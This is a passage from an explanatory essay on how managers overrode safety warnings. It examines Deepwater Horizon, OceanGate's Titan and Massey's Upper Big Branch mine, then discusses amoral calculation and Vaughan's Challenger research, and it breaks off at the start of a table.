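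Deference to BP also kept people quiet. The technician who had flown out with the extra centralizers was concerned enough about the cancellation to call his supervisor, who told him, "Third party, we do what the company man requests." Neither of them raised the concern with BP.

Transocean had also failed to warn the Deepwater Horizon's crew about a near miss in December 2009, when gas entered a North Sea well after its only barrier had passed a negative pressure test. On 14 April 2010, the company issued an advisory that tested barriers could fail, but sent it only to North Sea staff.

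Guide himself complained to Sims on 17 April that last-minute changes had left the well site leaders "flying by the seat of our pants", and that the operation would not succeed if this continued. Sims replied that he was about to leave for dance practice and would talk later. He later said he had taken the email as temporary frustration, and Guide's other emails that day support that reading. Guide also complained about "paranoia" among the engineers, so he was hardly asking for more caution. Even so, the investigators thought BP could have paused the work while its planning caught up.

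### Budgets, bonuses and injury counts

The National Oil Spill Commission blamed management failures at all three companies, but much of its criticism was about how they organised their work. In early April, for example, BP split engineering and operations into separate chains of command, leaving O'Bryan as the lowest-ranking manager with authority over both. Guide wrote that he no longer knew what he was allowed to decide.

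The Chemical Safety Board paid more attention to what senior managers measured and rewarded. It found that BP and Transocean judged offshore safety largely by deaths and personal injuries, such as those from slips and falls, according to Process Engineering's *BP 'slipped and tripped' to Macondo disaster* (2012). In 2007, after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the board had recommended better measures of the risk of major accidents. A rig with a good injury record can still be in danger of a blowout because, as the National Academies explained, large accidents mostly have different causes from injuries.

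The board also found that BP's offshore reviews had focused on financial risks (Insurance Journal, 2012). BP responded that it had introduced more rigorous safety indicators after the accident. The board's list of further failings at both companies, reproduced by OHS Insider, included inadequate performance contracts and bonus arrangements.

These findings help explain why senior managers may have felt reassured, but they do not link a bonus or budget to any of the three decisions. The most direct evidence of production pressure is that Guide mentioned time and cost when he rejected the centralizers, and that O'Bryan had recently asked his managers why their performance was below par.

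### How the companies and the courts divided the blame

Halliburton argued that BP, as the well's operator, was responsible for judging the cement and managing the risks. Transocean said its crew were tradesmen, not engineers, and could not be expected to interpret such a complicated test. BP's managers thought the crew knew how to run the test without detailed instructions. The investigators pointed out that Transocean did expect its crews to notice oil and gas entering a well during drilling, and the signs were the same.

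Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ruled in his *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) that BP's exploration subsidiary had caused the spill through gross negligence and willful misconduct. He found Transocean and Halliburton only negligent. He assigned 67% of the fault to BP and 30% to Transocean, according to vLex's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Legal Update*. Burr & Forman's *Judge Barbier Denies BP Attempt to Limit Clean Water Act Fines* notes that he based his ruling largely on decisions made on the rig shortly before the explosion. The ruling did not hold the parent company, BP p.l.c., liable. In 2016 BP settled the federal and state claims for about $20.8 billion.

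BP had already pleaded guilty in 2013 to criminal charges that included 11 counts of manslaughter. Transocean pleaded guilty to a pollution offence. Halliburton admitted destroying the results of simulations run after the blowout. According to prosecutors, those results had shown little difference between using six centralizers and 21. Prosecutors charged Kaluza and Vidrine with manslaughter but dropped those charges in 2015. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence, and a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offence in 2016. No one more senior at BP faced charges over the decisions that led to the blowout.

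## Why did OceanGate's chief executive keep diving the Titan?

Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, decided whether Titan was fit to dive and then piloted it himself, whereas no single person controlled the decisions on the Deepwater Horizon.

### The hull and its alarm

The wreck of the Titanic lies about 3,800 metres down, where the water pressure is nearly 380 times the air pressure at sea level. Submersibles for such depths usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder, 2.5 metres long and nearly 13 centimetres thick, with a titanium dome at each end. Carbon fibre is light, which made the vessel cheaper to transport and launch, and a cylinder has more usable room than a sphere of the same volume. Titan could carry five people, while the nine other submersibles known to be able to dive to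 4,000 metres carried two or three.

The cylinder consisted of hundreds of thin layers of fibre set in resin. If some layers separate, a flaw called a *delamination*, the layers on either side of the gap give each other less support against the pressure. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada knew of no other crewed deep-diving submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. It said that engineers would normally put full-scale hulls made of such a novel material through hundreds or possibly thousands of test cycles.

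The owner of a submersible can hire a *classification society*, an independent body that sets engineering standards, to check the design, watch the important tests and inspect the vessel regularly. OceanGate at first planned to have Titan classed. *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites a former engineering director who said that Rush paid for the process himself but decided it would take too long. The company gave up on classing Titan in 2018.

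OceanGate relied on acoustic sensors to detect damage to the hull. Carbon fibres make a noise when they break, and eight sensors inside Titan counted each noise that was loud enough as a "hit". A former engineering director said that 30 hits in one dive turned the pilot's display yellow, and that 50 turned it red, which meant the pilot had to abandon the dive. There was no audible alarm, and the count went back to zero after every dive. Canadian investigators could not establish exactly how OceanGate chose these thresholds. Rush oversaw the company's engineering decisions, though it isn't clear that he set the thresholds himself.

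### Three warnings about the first hull

David Lochridge, the director of marine operations whom OceanGate fired in January 2018, had reported gaps and delaminations in the pieces trimmed from the ends of the cylinder. OceanGate had already coated the cylinder, so he couldn't examine its outer surface. He asked for a full inspection of the hull, with the results provided before anyone dived in it.

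In a recorded discussion with Lochridge, Rush played down the American standard for crewed pressure vessels because the committee behind it was "a volunteer group". He also said Lochridge clearly had little confidence in Titan's engineering. Neither remark addressed whether the cylinder was sound. OceanGate began taking people down in Titan the next month, though no deeper than 37 metres before moving the tests to the Bahamas.

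Lochridge had also asked for proof that the viewport could withstand the pressure. Its manufacturer had rated it for only about 650 metres, according to the Canadian account, or 1,000 metres, according to the NTSB. The manufacturer recommended buying a second viewport of a standard design, certified for 4,000 metres, but OceanGate declined in order to save money. Lochridge's concern was reasonable, but investigators do not blame the viewport for the implosion.

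The next warning came from outside the company in early 2018, when members of a committee of the Marine Technology Society, an industry group, drafted a letter to Rush. They wrote that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could have results ranging "from minor to catastrophic" and urged him to test a prototype under a classification society's supervision. Dozens of people in the industry signed the letter. The Marine Technology Society never formally sent it, but the committee's chair told Rush its contents. One signatory also complained to Rush that OceanGate was implying that Titan was classed. According to the signatory, Rush answered that classification was "too expensive" and "not doable".

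Rush could have suspected the motives of the signatories, some of whom may have been competitors. That would not have been a good reason to reject independent testing, because the classification society, not the signatories, would have judged the results. OceanGate later changed its website to call Titan an "experimental submersible", although neither the Coast Guard nor the classification societies have such a category for vessels that carry passengers.

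The third warning was a crack that an employee found inside the cylinder after people aboard Titan heard cracking sounds on six dives in the Bahamas in 2019. OceanGate had already booked customers for that summer's expedition. The director of engineering, who lost his job after refusing to approve the trip, said he had told Rush that the hull was "done".

However, Rush did not take the cracked hull to the Titanic. OceanGate cancelled that summer's trip, then tested the hull in a pressure tank and found more cracks and delamination. It then postponed its 2020 expedition too. Rush was evidently willing to lose two seasons over a hull he accepted was damaged. He also seems to have concluded that a carbon-fibre hull would make enough noise to warn its pilot before it failed.

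### How the alarm took the place of testing

In 2020 OceanGate hired a contractor to calculate the strength of a replacement cylinder. The contractor had to assume the material was ideal, and recommended testing the real material for strength and stiffness. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded from the company's documents that nobody had done those tests. When the contractor asked how the hull would hold up over repeated dives, OceanGate replied that its acoustic system would detect damage in real time, and said the first hull had shown this.

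OceanGate had some evidence that its monitoring system could warn of a hull failure. In August 2020 the company stopped a pressure test on a one-third scale model because the monitoring data showed that the model was about to fail. But the engineers could end that test by releasing the pressure in the tank, whereas Titan had to surface. Coming up from the wreck took about two and a half hours, or roughly 26 metres a minute. If a pilot had turned back from the wreck at the first alarm, the pressure on the hull 15 minutes later would still have been about 90% of what it was at the bottom.

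The new cylinder was also made differently from the models. Both models had failed, or nearly failed, well short of the Titanic's depth because their carbon-fibre layers had wrinkled. Electroimpact, the company making the full-size cylinder, insisted on curing it in five separate layers to reduce the wrinkling, and agreed to pay the extra cost after OceanGate objected. To save money, OceanGate did not build a scale model by the new method. It therefore never learned what a hull of this kind sounds like before it fails, and it based the alarm thresholds on hulls made in other ways.

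Wrinkles formed in the new cylinder too, and OceanGate ground down the raised areas, cutting some of the fibres. The finished hull still passed four tests in a pressure tank and made fewer noises than the company had expected. It then completed 13 dives to the wreck in 2021 and 2022. By the calculation used for the shuttle's 24 launches, 13 successes rule out only a failure rate above about 21% per dive. Even that limit is too optimistic, because it assumes that the hull was as strong on the last dive as on the first.

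### The bang in July 2022

On 15 July 2022, as Titan came up from the wreck, people inside it and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of noise, and at about the same time the readings jumped on some of the strain gauges, which measured how much the hull was deforming. OceanGate told staff and passengers that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. Rush looked at the data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens."

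Titan made three more dives that month, two of them to the wreck. As a test, the dives could show only whether the hull survived. Two successful dives rule out only a failure rate above about 78%.

The strain readings were more informative. An undamaged hull should deform in proportion to the pressure, so strain should rise steadily with depth. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada compared readings from one gauge on top of the cylinder on two dives. In August 2021, strain rose 21% faster with depth over the first 300 metres than over the dive as a whole. On the first dive after the bang, it rose 98% faster over the first 300 metres.

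The NTSB found a similar change and concluded that the hull had probably delaminated at the time of the bang, and that OceanGate should have retired it immediately. The Canadian investigators were more cautious, saying nobody could tell whether the bang had caused the change because OceanGate had not inspected the hull thoroughly. Both agencies reached their findings after the accident, but from data OceanGate already had. The company had plotted strain against time instead of depth, which made it hard to compare dives.

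Rush may therefore have looked at the evidence of damage without recognising it. The alarm did not alert him, because none of the later dives produced the kind of noise that would trigger it. Three of its eight sensors registered nothing on any of the 2022 dives for which complete data survive. It is unclear whether anyone at OceanGate told Rush to stop diving after the bang, so his decision to continue fits the definition of an override less well than his response to Lochridge.

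### The decision to dive in 2023

After the 2022 season, OceanGate left Titan uncovered in a car park in St. John's, in freezing weather. If water had got into the hull, it could have frozen and forced the layers further apart. In 2023 the company towed Titan a total of about 2,900 nautical miles through open ocean, instead of carrying it on a ship's deck as in earlier years. OceanGate had never studied the effects of either change. The NTSB concluded that something had weakened the hull further after its last trip to the wreck in 2022, but could not determine what.

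In February 2023 the company also lost the employee who had made it possible to compare the hull's acoustic and strain readings, which left fewer people who could interpret the data. None of the first four dives of the 2023 season went deeper than ten metres, so they did not test how the hull would behave under high pressure. The fifth dive, on 18 June, was the trip to the Titanic.

Rush's reasoning in 2023 is less well documented than his earlier answers. OceanGate's risk assessment scored the dive 35. A score above 48 would have counted as one "strike", and it took three strikes to cancel a dive. The form's maintenance questions covered major repairs since the last dive, minor jobs still outstanding and changes to equipment. A hidden delamination would not have raised the score on any of these questions.

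Titan imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, seconds after its crew sent a message that they had dropped two weights. The NTSB treats this as a routine way of slowing the descent, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada notes that OceanGate's written procedure called for the pilot to drop them nearer the seabed. The implosion destroyed the dive data, so nobody knows whether the display had turned yellow or red. The NTSB attributes the implosion to buckling where the hull's layers had separated, while the Coast Guard thought it began either in the hull near its forward end or in a glued joint there, according to gCaptain.

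### Who could have stopped him?

On paper, Rush shared control of a dive with others. The mission director, who ran operations from the support ship, could cancel it, and anyone taking part could call a five-minute pause to think about safety. But the mission director worked for Rush, and the procedures mostly dealt with the day's weather, delays and equipment.

Staff disagreed about how open the company was to safety concerns. The operations manager said safety was something Rush "preached a lot", and an electrical engineer said OceanGate encouraged employees to speak up. Others, including Lochridge, testified that the company ignored their concerns, particularly about the design. Both accounts may be accurate, because the employees who praised the safety culture were mostly talking about injuries at work and saw the small boats as the biggest hazard. Questioning the hull was much riskier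 for employees than raising those issues.

Employees who raised safety concerns risked being sued as well as fired. Lochridge complained to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and told its investigator that the trimmed pieces of the hull were "like Swiss cheese". OceanGate then sued him, claiming among other things that he had broken a non-disclosure agreement. The lawsuit discouraged him from pursuing his complaint, which might have reached a regulator with the power to act, and he dropped it. Neither the OSHA investigator nor the responsible Coast Guard officer could later recall any contact between the two agencies about the complaint.

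Another employee, an operations technician, objected to calling paying passengers "mission specialists". He recalled in testimony that Rush had told him he would "buy himself a congressman" if the Coast Guard became a problem. The technician resigned. The label had a legal purpose. American law requires a Coast Guard inspection for any submersible that carries even one paying passenger, and the NTSB noted that OceanGate had meant to avoid oversight by giving its customers tasks.

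A company's directors can normally dismiss its chief executive, and its investors can refuse to give it more money. OceanGate's directors left Rush in charge until his death, but they seem to have had little practical control, since the Coast Guard found that he had sidelined them. It is harder to say what the investors did. Some may have known about the early problems, because OceanGate wrote to its "stakeholders" in December 2015 that part of a scale model had failed well short of its intended depth. It is unclear how much they later learned about the cracked hull or the bang. The first engineering director said that Rush was "extremely pressured for funding", so anyone willing to provide it could have insisted on more testing.

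OceanGate did approach one regulator, in the Bahamas, where it began to register Titan in August 2019. It stopped after the authorities there explained that they required submersibles to be classed. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Titan submersible operated without oversight* (2026) announced six recommendations to make such gaps in oversight harder to exploit. One would make international guidelines for passenger submersibles binding on any crewed submersible that dives in Canadian waters or uses a Canadian support ship. Canada's transport department had issued a bulletin on passenger submersibles that April, but could not enforce it.

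### Rush's case against classification

Rush argued that classification slowed innovation and that the industry's good safety record showed its rules were excessive. OceanGate added in a 2019 blog post that classification alone could not ensure safety, because inspectors came once a year at best and did not check that the operator followed its procedures.

This argument had some merit. No recognised standard existed for carbon-fibre submersible hulls, and classification societies do not generally approve the material, so classification could have taken a long time and might have ended in refusal. Jason Neubauer, who chaired the Coast Guard's inquiry, called for "clear options for operators who are exploring new concepts" and "a pathway for innovation", as *Coast Guard Investigation Reveals OceanGate Titan Tragedy Was Entirely “Preventable”* (2025) reported.

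The industry's record only weakly supports Rush's conclusion, though. The nine other submersibles able to reach 4,000 metres all had a classification society's review or followed a military standard. Their safety under outside review is little evidence of how an unclassed hull made of a new material would perform.

OceanGate's point about annual inspections also partly weakens its own case. The strain readings changed in July 2022 and the hull failed the following June, so an inspection before the 2023 season could have caught the damage in time. The inspector might still have missed it, since OceanGate's own staff thought ultrasound was impractical on such a thick hull. Classification would have been more useful earlier, when OceanGate would have had to prove that the hull was strong enough.

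The *safety factor* of a submersible is the depth at which it should fail divided by the greatest depth at which it may operate. OceanGate originally aimed for 2.25 and was willing to accept 1.5, but for the second hull it lowered its requirement to 1.25. After the accident, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada tested a piece trimmed from the end of that hull. The material's strength around the circumference gave a safety factor of only 1.11.

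One piece may not represent the whole cylinder. The NTSB's samples varied so much that, by the Canadian calculations, a hull as strong as the best sample would probably have survived, while one as weak as the worst could have used up more than 82% of its life before the last dive. But OceanGate had such trimmings before anyone dived in the second hull. Testing a few of them would hardly have slowed innovation, and the results would have shown that the calculations were based on a stronger material than the company had made. The hull failed on its 14th trip towards the Titanic, though OceanGate had originally wanted one that could make 10,000 dives to its full depth, or at least 1,000.

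The argument about innovation does not explain some of Rush's choices, such as those about the viewport and the missing scale model. In those cases, OceanGate turned down evidence about its own design because getting it would have cost money.

### Why sharing the risk did not make him cautious

Unlike the managers who approved Challenger's launch, Rush risked his own life by diving in Titan. People would naturally expect that to make a chief executive more careful.

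Being on board gives an executive a stronger reason to avoid a disaster, but it does not make his estimate of the risk more accurate. Suppose Rush would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying on a dive and believed the real chance was 1 in 10,000. He would dive even if he valued his life five times as highly. If the real chance was 1 in 14, the crude failure rate for Titan's second hull on trips to the wreck, he was taking about 70 times the risk he was willing to accept. His death is therefore easier to explain by misplaced confidence than by indifference to danger. Similarly, the founder of an AI company who expected to share in any disaster it caused could still underestimate the risk.

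People who doubt a vessel can stay ashore. OceanGate's first engineering director refused to dive in the hull he had designed for the Titan, although he said this was because he did not trust the operations crew. If doubters stay behind, a pilot's willingness to dive mainly shows that he is confident.

Passengers may find it reassuring when the head of the company dives with them. The Coast Guard found that Rush had also tried to misrepresent Titan as indestructible, according to The Maritime Executive. He was free to accept the danger for himself, but his three paying passengers and their guide needed a reliable estimate of the risk, and OceanGate had never done the tests that could have provided one.

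## How did Massey Energy's chief executive shape safety at Upper Big Branch?

Don Blankenship, the chief executive of Massey Energy, managed the Upper Big Branch mine through memos, reports and budgets. He influenced safety there mostly through standing priorities that put coal production first. Foremen and miners who ignored those priorities risked their jobs. Investigators did not trace the explosion to any one decision of his.

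### How a small flame became a large explosion

Coal seams give off methane, a colourless, odourless gas that explodes when it makes up 5% to 15% of the air. American mine operators must keep it below 1%. If methane explodes, the blast can throw settled coal dust into the air, where it burns too. The burning dust stirs up more dust ahead of it, so the explosion can travel for miles.

Mines use three basic controls to prevent this. Ventilation carries the methane away before it builds up. Water sprays on the cutting machine cool the metal and rock, which could otherwise get hot enough to ignite the gas. In *rock dusting*, crews spread crushed limestone over the coal dust so that the mixture won't burn. In 2010, federal law required at least 65% of the dust in most parts of a mine to be incombustible, and at least 80% in the passages that carried used air out.

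All three controls had failed by the afternoon of 5 April 2010. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) concluded that the company had installed only one of two required rows of extra roof supports near one end of the coal face. Part of the roof fell and restricted the airflow, which let methane gather. Two cutting bits on the *longwall shearer*, a machine that moves back and forth along the face, had worn flat, and seven of its spray nozzles were missing. The bits probably left streaks of hot metal on the sandstone that lit the gas.

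Someone switched off the shearer just before 3 p.m., and the miners nearby began to leave. About two minutes after the gas caught fire, the flame reached a larger pocket of methane. The explosion that followed ignited the coal dust and killed 29 men, some about 5,000 feet away.

Rock dusting might have confined the explosion to the area around the shearer. *Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011), the report of an independent panel appointed by West Virginia's governor, found that 79% of 1,803 dust samples taken after the explosion did not meet the federal standard. The mine relied on a two-man crew who did the dusting part-time, with a machine more than 25 years old that often clogged. On 23 March one of them wrote in his log, "I'm set up to fail here." Between 10 March and 4 April, the mine's own examiners noted 561 times that conveyor belts needed dusting, but recorded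 only 65 dustings.

### What Blankenship knew and what he ordered

The evidence about Blankenship himself comes mainly from his trial. In *United States of America v. Donald L. Blankenship*, the appeals judge Wynn (2017) summarised that evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, as courts do after a conviction, so his summary is not neutral.

Blankenship received daily reports of safety violations at Upper Big Branch. From mid-2009 a senior Massey safety official also warned him that these violations posed serious risks. The official told him the attitude at many of the company's mines was "if you can get the footage, we can pay the fines". According to the trial evidence, Blankenship kept pressing for more production at mines he knew were struggling to comply with the law.

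In one memo, the chief executive told supervisors to "run coal" and not to "build overcasts", structures that carry one stream of air over another. In another message he wrote, "We'll worry about ventilation or other issues at an appropriate time." McAteer and colleagues found that Upper Big Branch often used airlock doors where it could have built overcasts. Doors are cheaper and quicker to install, but they leak, vehicles damage them, and people can leave them open. Nobody has shown that the memo caused the mine to use doors, though managers who followed it would have had good reason to choose them.

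Blankenship also told Chris Blanchard, who ran the mine as president of a Massey subsidiary, to reopen a section that had no legal passage for carrying used air out. This is the closest the trial evidence comes to an override, because Blankenship ordered him to proceed despite a specific defect. Wynn does not say whether Blanchard or anyone else had objected.

Employees told Blankenship that a shortage of workers was a key reason for the mine's many violations, yet Massey cut the workforce there less than two months before the explosion. Wynn reasonably inferred that Blankenship must have approved the cut, since he supervised staffing so closely.

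Foremen reported the longwall's output every 30 minutes, and managers passed the figures up to Massey's headquarters. Other forms recorded how many seconds it took to load coal or install a row of roof bolts, but had no entry for the amount of rock dust applied. Foremen who stopped work because of bad ventilation were told to write only "downtime". Headquarters could therefore learn quickly that a section had stopped without learning that bad ventilation was the reason.

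Fines were a weak deterrent. McAteer and colleagues calculated that MSHA proposed nearly $2 million in penalties at the mine between 2000 and 2009, and that Massey had paid a third of that by May 2011. Penalties proposed for 2009 and early 2010 came to about $1.1 million, roughly 1% of the company's 2009 profit of $104.4 million.

Blanchard told a grand jury that Blankenship had said it was "cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines" than to comply. The size of the fines makes the remark believable. But at the trial, Blanchard denied conspiring with Blankenship to break the law and said the government had threatened to prosecute him if he didn't testify to the grand jury.

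Blankenship told a Senate subcommittee that safety had been his first priority since he joined Massey's management. He had created a safety programme called S-1, which he said included more than 120 rules and equipment improvements that went beyond the law. Many of them, such as reflective clothing, protective boots and seat belts, helped prevent everyday injuries but could not prevent an explosion. Several miners told investigators that the programme was a slogan or that production came first. Massey also cited its low injury rate, but MSHA's audit found that Upper Big Branch had twice as many accidents in 2009 as the company reported.

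Blankenship sometimes looked for bad news. In January 2006 he sent a troubleshooter to Aracoma, another Massey mine. The troubleshooter wrote to him that managers had said in their safety reports that everything was okay when it was not. Six days later, a fire there killed two miners. The memo reached Blankenship too late to be strong evidence that he neglected Aracoma, but he had learned, four years before Upper Big Branch exploded, that reassuring reports from his mines could be wrong.

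### How managers enforced the priorities

Brian Collins, a foreman at Upper Big Branch, once found too little air in his section and kept his crew from mining for about an hour while he had it fixed. He said a vice president suspended him for three days for "poor work performance". Dean Jones, another foreman, who later died in the explosion, also stopped work because there was too little air. His wife said Blanchard sent him a message to "get it in the coal".

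MSHA heard similar evidence from other witnesses. When a foreman stopped production to repair the ventilation, someone overheard Blanchard threaten to "bring the whole crew outside and get rid of every one of you". Much of this testimony is second-hand, and Blanchard, Blankenship and 16 other company officials used their constitutional right not to answer investigators' questions. But several people described much the same response to a stoppage.

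Massey also offered some miners higher pay and bonuses if they agreed to stay for three years. A miner who left early or was fired for poor performance had to repay the pre-tax amount of the extra money. This gave these miners a financial reason not to annoy their managers.

MSHA's hotline for anonymous complaints received none about conditions underground at Upper Big Branch in about four years. Given the mine's inspection record, the miners probably had problems to report. Michael Ferrell, who had worked there as a foreman, did raise concerns with a state inspector, and he said that Massey fired him for it. His friend Gary Wayne Quarles, a shearer operator who died in the explosion, told him the day before that he was "just scared to death to go to work".

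Managers also hid hazards from inspectors. The mine's dispatchers testified that they had orders to warn miners underground whenever inspectors arrived, and would face consequences if they didn't. The warnings gave crews time to fix or conceal hazards, and managers sometimes changed the airflow in areas inspectors planned to visit. Hughie Stover, the mine's head of security, told investigators that company policy forbade such warnings. In October 2011 a federal jury convicted him of lying, after hearing evidence that he had told guards to give the warnings.

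Staff recorded in the mine's internal book, but not in the official examination book, that sprays had been removed from the shearer. Miners testified that managers had pressed them not to write hazards in the official book. Investigators found that one foreman had entered gas readings while his methane detector was switched off. But the hundreds of unanswered requests for rock dusting were in the official records, which inspectors could read.

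### Massey's theory of a sudden rush of gas

Massey said nobody could have prevented the explosion. In July 2010 it proposed that a huge volume of methane or natural gas had burst through a crack in the floor and overwhelmed the ventilation. "The physics of natural law and God trump whatever man tries to do," Blankenship told the National Press Club that month. The company also said the mine had been well rock-dusted.

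Both claims had some support. Gas had burst from the mine's floor in 2003 and 2004, and an MSHA assistant district manager testified that the rock dusting had looked very good whenever he was there. MSHA accepted that methane had probably entered through cracks in the floor on the day of the explosion, but concluded that the amount was small.

Massey officials told the victims' families that the crack was 100 to 150 feet long, but the official investigators measured it at 36 feet. It was only 4 or 5 inches deep, the rock below it was undisturbed, and the investigators never detected methane coming from it.

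The path of the flame also contradicted the theory. McAteer and colleagues reasoned that a million cubic feet of methane would have produced about five million cubic feet of flame, which would have swept along the coal face. Dust samples showed that no flame had crossed the face, and some roof supports near the starting point were still standing. But the flame reached places nearly a mile away, which made sense if coal dust had fed it.

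Massey objected that the dust-testing method was faulty, and cited a legal dispute over samples taken after a 2001 explosion in an Alabama mine. But rescuers in that mine had pumped in 30 million gallons of water, which moved the dust around, and spread 88 tons of rock dust before anyone took samples. Nobody had added rock dust at Upper Big Branch before the sampling.

Even if Massey was right about the gas, the event was foreseeable. After the 2004 burst, MSHA's specialists recommended more air at the coal face and a plan for dealing with future bursts. The governor's panel found no evidence that the mine's managers had followed this advice.

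### What the regulators missed

MSHA's district office does not seem to have asked the company to follow it either. In 2009, however, the agency's inspectors spent 1,854 hours at the mine and issued 515 citations and orders, about one for every three and a half hours. (Wynn counts 549 violations.) The inspectors ordered miners out of parts of the mine 48 times that year, a rate nearly 19 times the national average.

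Yet MSHA did not use its strongest powers. It could fine a company up to $220,000 for a "flagrant" violation, meaning a repeated failure to correct a known and serious hazard. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, MSHA cited no flagrant violations at Upper Big Branch before the explosion and 21 afterwards. It could also impose tougher sanctions on a mine with a pattern of serious violations. The agency said it should have warned Upper Big Branch about these sanctions in October 2009, but a computer error prevented it.

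State inspectors judged rock dusting by eye because West Virginia had no laboratory to test the dust. The state's inspector for the mine last visited the longwall in mid-December 2009, almost four months before the explosion.

Massey blamed MSHA, saying the agency had forced it to make dangerous changes to the ventilation. The panel responded that designing a safe system was the company's job, and that Massey could have stopped production if it thought the required changes were unsafe. The company had submitted more than 40 revisions to its ventilation plan in seven months, and MSHA rejected at least six because they conflicted with safety rules.

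According to Safety+Health's *Union report blames Massey Energy for UBB mine explosion*, the miners' union called Massey "solely responsible" for the conditions in the mine but also wanted an independent review of MSHA's district office. The panel was harsher on the regulators, concluding that MSHA had failed in its duty to protect the miners. MSHA had an interest in blaming the company because it had failed to prevent the disaster it was investigating. But the panel, which had no such interest, agreed with MSHA about how the explosion had started and spread.

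### What the jury decided about Blankenship

Blankenship retired in December 2010, and Alpha Natural Resources, another coal company, bought Massey in 2011. That December, Alpha settled the criminal case against Massey by agreeing to spend nearly $210 million on safety measures, outstanding fines and restitution to the families. Prosecutors could still charge individuals under the settlement.

A grand jury indicted Blankenship in November 2014. By the time of his trial in 2015, he faced three counts:

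- conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards and to defraud the regulators who enforced them
- making false statements to the Securities and Exchange Commission about Massey's safety compliance
- securities fraud

After a six-week trial, the jury convicted him of conspiring to violate the safety standards and acquitted him of everything else, including the felony charges. Maryland Appellate Blog's *Fourth Circuit delves into the conundrum of willfulness* (2017) explains that the conviction was for a misdemeanour. The judge imposed the maximum sentence this allowed, a year in prison and a $250,000 fine.

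The main dispute on appeal was over the word "wilfully". The trial judge had told the jury it could convict Blankenship if he had acted with reckless disregard for whether he would cause a violation. His lawyers argued that this allowed a conviction without proof that he knew he was breaking the law. In January 2017 the appeals court unanimously rejected their argument. Wynn compared Blankenship to someone who drives a car knowing its brakes don't work, which is a crime even if the driver doesn't want to hurt anyone.

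To convict Blankenship, the jury did not have to find that he wanted the violations to continue or expected an explosion, so the verdict is limited evidence of his motives. The indictment described rules on ventilation, inspections, roof supports and coal dust without citing particular regulations, so the conviction also doesn't tie him to any one of the failures that caused the explosion. Prosecutors did not prove the other charges, that he had deceived regulators and investors, but his acquittal on them doesn't establish that Massey was honest with either group.

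Blankenship asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but his conviction stood. He later challenged it again because prosecutors had failed to give his lawyers documents before the trial, including records of interviews with seven Massey employees and internal MSHA emails, some of them hostile to him and his company. In 2021 the appeals court agreed that the government should have disclosed the documents, but upheld the conviction because they probably would not have changed the verdict, according to Justia's *United States v. Blankenship* (2021). The emails might have helped his lawyers question the inspectors' fairness, but his own memos would still have been evidence against him.

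## Did those who overruled the warnings know the risk they were taking?

The jury that convicted Blankenship did not have to decide how dangerous he thought the mine was, though that is usually what people most want to know about a manager who went ahead after a warning. Such a manager may have understood a serious risk to other people and accepted it because he expected to gain more than he would pay in penalties, which is *amoral calculation*. Or he may have sincerely but mistakenly believed the risk was acceptable, based on evidence that reasonable people could read differently, which is *honest judgment under ambiguity*.

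### The amoral calculator

In a 1984 essay, the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz described several kinds of company that break regulations. The best known is the amoral calculator, which obeys the law only when obedience pays. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), gives the condition. Managers break the law to reach the company's goals unless the penalties they expect, allowing for the chance of delaying or escaping them, exceed what the company would gain. If G is the gain, F is the penalty and c is the chance of having to pay it, the company breaks the rule when

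G > cF

Over a decade, Massey had paid about a third of the penalties that regulators proposed at Upper Big Branch. If that share is a fair guide to how much of any fine the company could expect to pay, a proposed $60,000 fine would cost it about $20,000 on average. A manager who weighed only the money would leave a ventilation fault alone if stopping to repair it would lose more than that.

A disaster would cost the company something too. If p is the chance of a disaster and K is what the company itself would lose, the condition becomes

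G > cF + pK

K can be much smaller than the full loss, because the company does not bear most of the harm to the dead and their families. The calculation is amoral because it leaves out that harm.

The condition also shows why motive is hard to establish. A manager may treat pK as small because he gives little weight to other people's deaths, which makes K small, or because he sincerely thinks p is close to zero. He goes ahead in either case, so we can't infer what he believed from the decision alone.

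Kagan and Scholz thought that some companies break rules out of calculation, some because they consider the rules unreasonable, and others because they are badly organised or misunderstand what the rules require. Rush looks more like someone who objected to the rules on principle, since he argued openly that classification slowed innovation.

Researchers have seldom found direct evidence of managers weighing costs against benefits. Vaughan cites a 1989 study by Peter Grabosky of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found signs of careful weighing in only two. That is weak evidence of how common such calculation is, because the sample is small and a calculating manager has good reason not to write his reasoning down. Vaughan also reinterprets a classic study of price-fixing among makers of heavy electrical equipment. In her reading, the executives knew they were breaking the law,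 but they were following the customs of their industry and did not regard their conduct as deviant. Similarly, a manager can knowingly break a safety rule without believing that anyone is in danger.

### What Vaughan found in NASA's records

Vaughan began her research on Challenger expecting to find that managers had calculated the risk and launched anyway. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (winter 2025–26), she recalls that the launch had looked like "a typical case of misconduct", with production pressure and broken rules. She told Times Higher Education that she expected hindsight to distort people's memories of such a public disaster, so she spent years reading documents written at the time before interviewing anyone. The National Archives held more than 200,000 of these documents, along with over 9,000 pages of sworn testimony.

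In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (enlarged edition, 2015; first published 1996), Vaughan calls the launch a mistake, not misconduct. After reading the documents, she changed her mind and concluded that the Presidential Commission had misunderstood the language NASA's managers used, and that actions it had condemned as violations followed the agency's own rules. She attributes the launch to the normalization of deviance, production pressure built into NASA's culture, and the way the organisation split information between its offices.

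The O-ring history shows how normalization works. Engineers found damage, looked for its cause, and decided how much they could safely accept. Later damage then looked less alarming because they compared it with what they had already accepted. The table follows *The Challenger Accident*, the chapter from Marshall's official history.

| Flight | What engineers found | How they explained it | What they accepted afterwards |
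|---|---|---|---|
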